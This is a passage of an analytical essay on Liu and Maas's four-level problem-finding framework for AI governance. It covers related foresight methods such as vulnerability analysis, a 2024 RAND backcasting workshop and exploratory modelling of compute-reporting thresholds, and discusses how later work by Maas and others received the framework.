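They call the first "intra-level failure modes", ways that work within a level can go wrong. A lawyer who tests the tank-hunting drone only in summer, and so misses that it mistakes warm buses for tanks in winter, has done Level 0 work badly and needs a better test. The lawyer who approves each drone correctly but never considers their combined effect has done Level 0 work well, and more testing would not help. Many problems in AI governance probably come from ordinary work done carelessly, so not every failure is a reason to move to a higher level.

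"Between-level complementarities" are ways the levels help each other. Once someone at Level 2 has noticed that inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a weapon is autonomous, people at Level 1 have a new puzzle and might propose tamper-proof records of who approved each attack. Investigators at Level 0 could use those records when a drone hits an ambulance. Collected over 20 years, the same records would show people at Level 3 whether human approval was becoming a formality. These complementarities are the best argument for having a framework, because people now working at different levels may never read each other's work.

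"Within-level path dependencies" arise when early work at a level constrains what comes after it. Liu and colleagues observe that new law has to fit precedent, familiar metaphors and ordinary people's understanding. If diplomats write a treaty that defines the weapons it covers as those that act without a human, later meetings will probably keep refining that definition. A network that selects and ranks the targets but leaves a soldier to press the button might then fall outside the treaty. This is one reason to take seriously the Copenhagen group's wish to move the debate away from "autonomy". Path dependency can also occur at Level 3, since an institute that has built its reputation on one scenario will be slow to give it up.

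The last reflection, on the "Governance Goldilocks Zone", concerns the limits of governance. Astronomers use "Goldilocks zone" for the distances from a star at which a planet is neither too hot nor too cold for liquid water. The abstract does not list the equivalent conditions for governance, but timing is plausibly one. Before anyone has built an autonomous weapon, states may not know what to ban, and they could end up with something like the Centre of the Earth Treaty. Once militias in 50 countries can assemble one from cheap parts, a ban may be impossible to enforce. States may therefore be able to govern these weapons only between those two points, if at all.

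How firm such boundaries are is an open question. Liu and colleagues argue that a legal system should in principle be able to adapt to nearly any challenge that people can describe in ordinary language, and that the obstacles are usually practical or political. Political boundaries can move; for example, a massacre by malfunctioning drones might do more to bring about a binding treaty than another decade of meetings. So before calling an issue ungovernable, a strategist should ask whether it is ungovernable in principle or only under current politics.

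### Whether the levels are distinct, and who decides

The boundaries between the levels are blurry. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law has a gap, so they will disagree about whether an issue belongs at Level 0 or Level 1. The problem of verifying a ban starts at Level 2 but becomes a Level 1 puzzle once somebody states it clearly. A slow loss of the ability to make treaties belongs at Level 2 as a disruption of governance and at Level 3 as a long-run path to avoid.

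This matters less if the levels are ways of approaching an issue rather than categories for sorting issues. The abstract supports that reading, since Liu and Maas write that problem-solving research approaches issues "from a perspective" of business-as-usual or puzzle-solving. One person could look at the same drone from all four perspectives. But anyone using the framework to divide a research budget would have to decide what counts as work at each level, and two careful people could reach quite different totals.

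Deciding that an issue needs a higher level of governance is also partly a political act. Liu and colleagues discuss a version of this problem for legal disruption. An analyst can call something disruptive only after a legal system has recognised it as beyond its current rules. This avoids second-guessing officials, but the analyst identifies the problem only once it has become obvious. Alternatively, the analyst can argue that something should count as disruptive even though officials do not yet see it that way, which requires a standard for what counts.

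Liu and Maas offer three standards and do not choose between them. The analyst can hold officials to their own stated goals, appeal to the conditions that anyone needs in order to have values and act on them (an idea they take from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword), or rely on ordinary political principles. The first is the least controversial. If a government wants to reduce unemployment and blames migrants for job losses that automation caused, an analyst can accept that goal and still show that closing the border will not achieve it. Similarly, if states say they want human control over weapons, anyone can ask whether 18 seconds per target provides it.

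This standard is much less useful at Level 3, because few governments have stated goals for the next 50 years. Analysts have to rely more on contested values, and a state with advanced weapons is likely to see different dangers than a state without them does. Governments can also exploit the choice of level. A government that opposes a ban on autonomous weapons can insist that existing law already covers them, or agree that the issue is profound and ask for another ten years to study it.

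## How problems can be looked for, and how the framework was received

Liu and Maas name no foresight method in their abstract. Their keywords include "macrostrategic trajectories & destinations", so they presumably want people to consider where a society should go as well as what could go wrong. A civil servant who agreed would still need a way to look for problems, and three existing methods seem suitable: studying society's weaknesses, reasoning back from a desirable future, and testing a policy against thousands of simulated futures. None was designed around the framework's four levels, so matching them to levels takes some judgement.

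### Studying weaknesses as well as threats

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Maas and their Copenhagen colleague Kristian Cedervall Lauta, who studies disaster law, developed a typology of risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They thought researchers had focused too much on hazards, such as an asteroid or a pandemic. They wanted more work on vulnerability, meaning weaknesses that make a society more likely to give way, and on exposure, meaning the ways a hazard can reach those weaknesses. Liu's University of Copenhagen profile links the article to scepticism about "one-hit knock-out existential threats" and an interest in how poor governance could contribute to civilisational decline.

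A researcher using this approach starts with something society depends on and asks what would make it fail. Suppose 90% of a country's hospitals use the same AI system to set drug doses. The researcher finds that young doctors no longer learn to work out doses themselves (a vulnerability) and that nearly every hospital relies on one company (an exposure). The researcher then asks which hazards could do the damage, such as a software fault, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy. The result is a list of weaknesses and possible remedies. One remedy would be for doctors to practise setting doses without the system twice a year, which would make patients safer in all three cases and probably also if the system failed for a reason nobody had foreseen.

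Disaster researchers often summarise the relationship as risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The formula is a useful reminder that there are three things to work on, but the arithmetic can mislead. Suppose the company supplies 90% of hospitals and has a 1% chance of failing in any year. On average, 0.9% of hospitals then lose their system each year. If the government splits the market between two companies, each with 45% of hospitals and its own 1% chance of failing, the average is still 0.9%. But the chance that all of these hospitals lose their systems in the same year drops from 1% to 0.01%, provided the two failures are independent. For someone worried about catastrophe, that is a large improvement, but it would disappear if both companies had built their systems on the same model.

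The typology fits Level 2 best when the weakness lies in governance itself, as when inspectors rely on the same software they are supposed to inspect. It also suits Level 3, because weaknesses can build up over decades without any single event drawing attention to them. Its main drawback is that every society has thousands of weaknesses, so a government still needs some idea of which hazards are likely before it can decide which weaknesses to fix first.

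### Reasoning back from a future people want

In backcasting, people imagine they already live in a future they would like and then work out how society got there. John Robinson developed the method in the 1980s, originally for energy policy. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) describe a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024, where the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute tried the method on AI. Lempert and colleagues argue that asking what is most likely to happen can make people passive, whereas backcasters ask what they would like to happen and how to bring it about.

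The organisers supplied two imagined worlds set in 2045. In "Rising Choir", billions of people make decisions together through an open-source AI tool that gathers and combines their opinions. Humanoid robots, two per person, do over 95% of daily tasks. The world economy has grown twentyfold. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

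The participants split into two groups, one for each world, and pretended to have written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had unexpectedly made people flourish. They had to say what happened between 2025 and 2030, what followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist then interviewed a member of each group about the "book". Over lunch, the organisers presented three case studies from the 19th and early 20th centuries, covering technology that displaced workers, investment booms and crashes, and monopolies. In the afternoon, the groups revised their accounts and discussed what governments should do in the near term.

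The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. Participants doubted, with good reason, that AI would raise productivity so much. The economy would have to grow by about 16% a year to grow twentyfold in 20 years, and at 3% a year it would not double. The Singularis group found a more plausible path. Patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI implants as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually turn into enhancements for healthy people. The group then asked where treatment ends and enhancement begins, and who should decide who gets enhanced.

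That question is a fairly good example of problem-finding. A regulator who approves each implant as a medical device might never face it, because each approval would be reasonable by itself. By the end of the day, participants had also identified several problems for today's governments. For example, AI monopolies may form too quickly for traditional competition law, and countries may adopt conflicting rules unless they cooperate.

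Lempert and colleagues think the history broadened the discussion, since the groups moved from criticising the scenarios in the morning to rethinking institutions in the afternoon. This may be right, but by then the participants had also had several hours to get used to an odd exercise. The organisers did not formally evaluate the effect, and they suggest that future organisers run some workshops without the case studies for comparison. The method is also harder to use for problem-finding because the case studies may suggest some of the problems that participants raise. Monopoly, unstable investment and displaced workers were prominent in the closing discussion, but they were also the subjects of the case studies, and the participants had received a 30-page description of these before the workshop.

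The choice of participants and scenarios matters for the same reason. Most of the 12 participants already had some connection with RAND or the Long Run Institute, and none of them wrote the scenarios. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future participants write their own, even if this takes a second day, and that organisers invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, makes the related point that in anticipatory governance generally, the assumptions behind a policy are rarely neutral and tend to serve particular groups. Since people cannot avoid making assumptions, it advises them to ask whom their assumptions serve and to try others.

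Backcasting serves Level 3 most directly, since Liu and Maas want communities to rally around shared visions. It can also produce near-term puzzles for Level 1. People do not have to agree on a vision for backcasting to work, because a policy may be compatible with several visions. Someone who wants the decentralised world and someone who wants the enhanced one could both support stronger competition law.

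### Testing a policy against many futures

Exploratory modelling is the most mathematical of the three methods. The modeller runs a model thousands of times with different assumptions to find out when a policy would fail, rather than to predict what will happen. Steven Bankes named the method in the early 1990s while at RAND, and Lempert and others later developed it into a way of making decisions under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the odds.

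The modeller needs four inputs, which practitioners abbreviate as XLRM: the uncertainties that nobody controls (X), the policy levers that somebody does control (L), the relations that connect causes to effects (R), and the measures of success (M). Suppose a law requires companies to report any AI model that they train with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and suppose a dangerous ability currently takes 10²⁷. Better algorithms reduce that requirement by a factor of *f* each year, and nobody knows *f*. After *t* years, a company needs only 10²⁷/*f*ᵗ calculations, so the law misses the dangerous model once

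10²⁷/*f*ᵗ < 10²⁶, or *f*ᵗ > 10.

The law works for almost nine years if *f* is 1.3, but fails in just over two if *f* is 3. It lasts five years only if *f* is about 1.58 or less.

The modeller now tries a different policy, halving the reporting threshold every year. The law then lasts five years as long as *f* is below about 3.17. But after five years, companies must report models 32 times smaller than before, most of them probably harmless. A real study would have dozens of uncertainties and several measures of success, so modellers use search algorithms to find policies that cannot do better on one measure without doing worse on another. They then retest those policies on a much larger set of scenarios. The results show the conditions under which each policy fails and the trade-offs between policies, but politicians still have to choose one.

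The results can look more objective than they are. If the modeller tries values of *f* spread evenly between 1 and 4, the fixed threshold lasts five years in about 20% of runs and the falling one in 72%. If the values run from 1 to 10, the figures drop to about 7% and 24%. The percentages depend on the range the modeller chose, so they are not probabilities. The method can support conclusions of a more comparative kind, such as that the falling threshold is better at catching dangerous models in both cases.

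A more serious limit for problem-finding is that the modeller has to write the relations before running the model. In this example, a company might get the dangerous ability by linking a thousand small models, each below the threshold. The equations leave out that possibility, so no number of runs would reveal it. Exploratory modelling therefore works best at Level 1, where someone has proposed a rule and wants to know when it will fail. It can serve Level 2 if the modeller lets the regulator's staff, budget or authority change during the run, and Level 3 if the runs cover several decades. At every level, somebody else, perhaps in a workshop, usually has to think of the important variable first.

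### What became of the framework

There is little sign that researchers other than Liu and Maas have applied the four levels to new problems. Liu cited the paper in an article on AI and human rights in the same year, and Liu's University of Copenhagen profile presents the paper as part of a larger effort to develop the idea of legal disruption. Neither shows how independent readers received the paper. A citation count would not show this either, since someone can cite the paper only for its claim that AI creates wicked problems.

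Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, takes up a closely related question without mentioning Liu and Maas in the abstract, so it is safer to treat it as parallel work. Ojanen objects that people group climate change, infrastructure and new technology together as "long-term problems" without asking how they differ, and compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes:

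- scientific certainty
- spatial extent
- timing
- linearity
- path dependence
- accountability
- capacity to address the problem
- cost

Ojanen finds a clearer conflict between generations over climate change than over AI, and concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem to govern. Ojanen recommends precaution for both because either could lead to irreversible outcomes, such as a climate tipping point or an advanced AI system with the wrong goals.

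Liu and Maas suggest that other policy fields could use their framework, but if long-term problems differ in eight ways, a method that works for one may not work for another. People who cut emissions now make sacrifices that mostly benefit their descendants, so the main difficulty may be persuading them to act on a problem scientists have already described. More of the harm from AI could reach people alive today, but there is less agreement on what that harm will be. Problem-finding therefore looks more useful for AI than for climate change, although this is an inference from Ojanen's comparison and not one of its findings.

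Liu also teaches problem-finding. Liu's University of Copenhagen profile lists doctoral courses on legal disruption and on ignorance and uncertainty, whose stated purpose is to engage students with "the challenge of problem-finding", as opposed to traditional problem-solving. Liu also runs a master's course on AI and legal disruption in which each seminar ends with more problems than it started with. Students published a collection of their final papers from the course, and Liu won the university's Harald teaching prize in 2021. This is good evidence that students like the approach, but not that they go on to find more important problems than other lawyers do, which is harder to test.

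In 2023, Liu received 846,891 Danish kroner to write a book. According to the grant summary in the Carlsberg Foundation's *Why Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), countries racing to regulate AI have forgotten why it needs regulation, and the book will describe the good worlds people could build with AI. These points resemble the complaint about pre-defined problems and the search for shared visions at Level 3, but the summary does not mention the 2021 paper.

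Maas moved towards mapping the field in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), which lists 15 approaches to governing AI that could transform society. The "Partisan" approach, for example, is to help one well-meaning developer build such AI first, and the "Containing" approach is to coordinate to delay or prevent it. The "Exploratory" approach comes closest to problem-finding. Its supporters think people are still too uncertain to act safely and should do research first. The 15th entry, "Perspective X", is left blank for "something entirely different" that Maas had not thought of.

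Leaving a space blank is honest, but it doesn't help anyone fill it. One reader asked where Maas would put a plan to tell everyone accurately how dangerous AI is and trust them to act sensibly. Maas placed it under two existing headings, as a way either to win support for a specific policy or to improve how important decision-makers think. That may have been right, but it also shows how easily someone with 14 categories can fit a new suggestion into one of them. Any framework carries this risk, including one with four levels.

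Another reader objected that nobody has to choose, since there are many ways to make the future go better and people should pursue more or less all of them. Maas largely agreed, and thought a mixture was probably best given so much uncertainty. But some approaches conflict, since some involve talking openly to policymakers about AI that matches human abilities and others involve avoiding the subject. Maas tentatively planned to pursue a mixture by default and switch to more drastic options if such AI seemed very close or very unlikely to be made safe. The value of a map like this therefore depends on people noticing when conditions have changed, and Maas welcomed a suggestion to add, for each approach, the evidence that should change someone's mind about it.

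A year later, Maas (2023) divided research into three kinds in *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. Problem-clarifying research is about understanding the challenges that advanced AI poses for governance, a second kind maps who could act and by what means, and a third makes concrete proposals. Problem-clarifying is a more modest idea than problem-finding, because people can clarify a problem only after somebody has noticed it. It could still cover much of what Liu and Maas had in mind, since they were also interested in problems that people had noticed but stated badly. The review's abstract does not trace the category to their paper.

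Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) goes further towards sorting problems. As Rayón-Viña (2026) explains in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas wants regulators to ask what kind of problem they face before choosing a remedy. The book offers six "logics": ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, common benefits, and disruption of governance. An AI system that helps criminals write malicious software is a security threat, and calls for different tools from one that slowly shifts power from workers to employers, which is a structural change. Disruption of governance is essentially the concern of Level 2. But the book's three main themes (social and technical change, disruption of governance, and overlapping international institutions) were already in Maas's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence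 Governance under Change*, submitted five months before *Solving for X?* appeared, so the book and the paper seem to share a common origin rather than one having grown out of the other.

According to Rayón-Viña, Maas also warns in the book that people who focus on the technology tend to exaggerate what is new about it and overlook older problems such as market power and inequality. People looking for unrecognised problems with AI may be tempted to do the same. For example, a landlord's pricing software may look like a new kind of threat when the underlying problem is that one company owns most of the flats in town.

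### Whether governments could do this work

Rayón-Viña makes two criticisms of the book that also matter for problem-finding. The first is that regulators would need analytical skills and cross-sector coordination that many administrations lack. The second is that Maas expects networks of experts to fill this gap but does not explain in detail who would build, fund or oversee them.

This is, if anything, a bigger difficulty for problem-finding, because a regulator with six logics at least has a list to work from. If an agency with 20 staff and 4,000 complaints a year assigns two people to look for unrecognised problems, each of the other 18 has to handle about 222 complaints instead of 200, an increase of 11%. The backlog will be obvious within months, while those two may find nothing for years. A minister defending the agency's budget will find it hard to justify keeping the two searchers.

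Universities could search for problems instead and pass on what they find. But participants in the 2024 workshop thought that universities lacked the money even to reproduce commercial laboratories' results, and that many leading researchers move to industry. They also said that governments have few sources of up-to-date technical advice apart from people who work for large technology companies. If they were right, many of the people best able to find a problem would work for the companies that might be causing it.

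The other criticism is that Maas says too little about power: who gains and loses from each reform, and why anyone who profits from secrecy would accept limits on it. This criticism also applies to problem-finding. A regulator cannot penalise a company for a harm that nobody has described, so the company has a reason to keep its records secret. Powerful groups can also use a problem that someone else has found. Workshop participants recalled that after scientists published open letters about the dangers of AI, large companies proposed licensing schemes that could have protected them from smaller competitors.

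The criticism counts only partly against Liu and Maas, because problem-finding can help people with little power. Once a researcher describes a harm that tenants or job applicants had not noticed, they can campaign against it. To describe such a harm, the researcher would often need a legal right to see company records and funding from outside the industry. A legislature would have to grant that right and probably provide much of the funding, against the companies' wishes.
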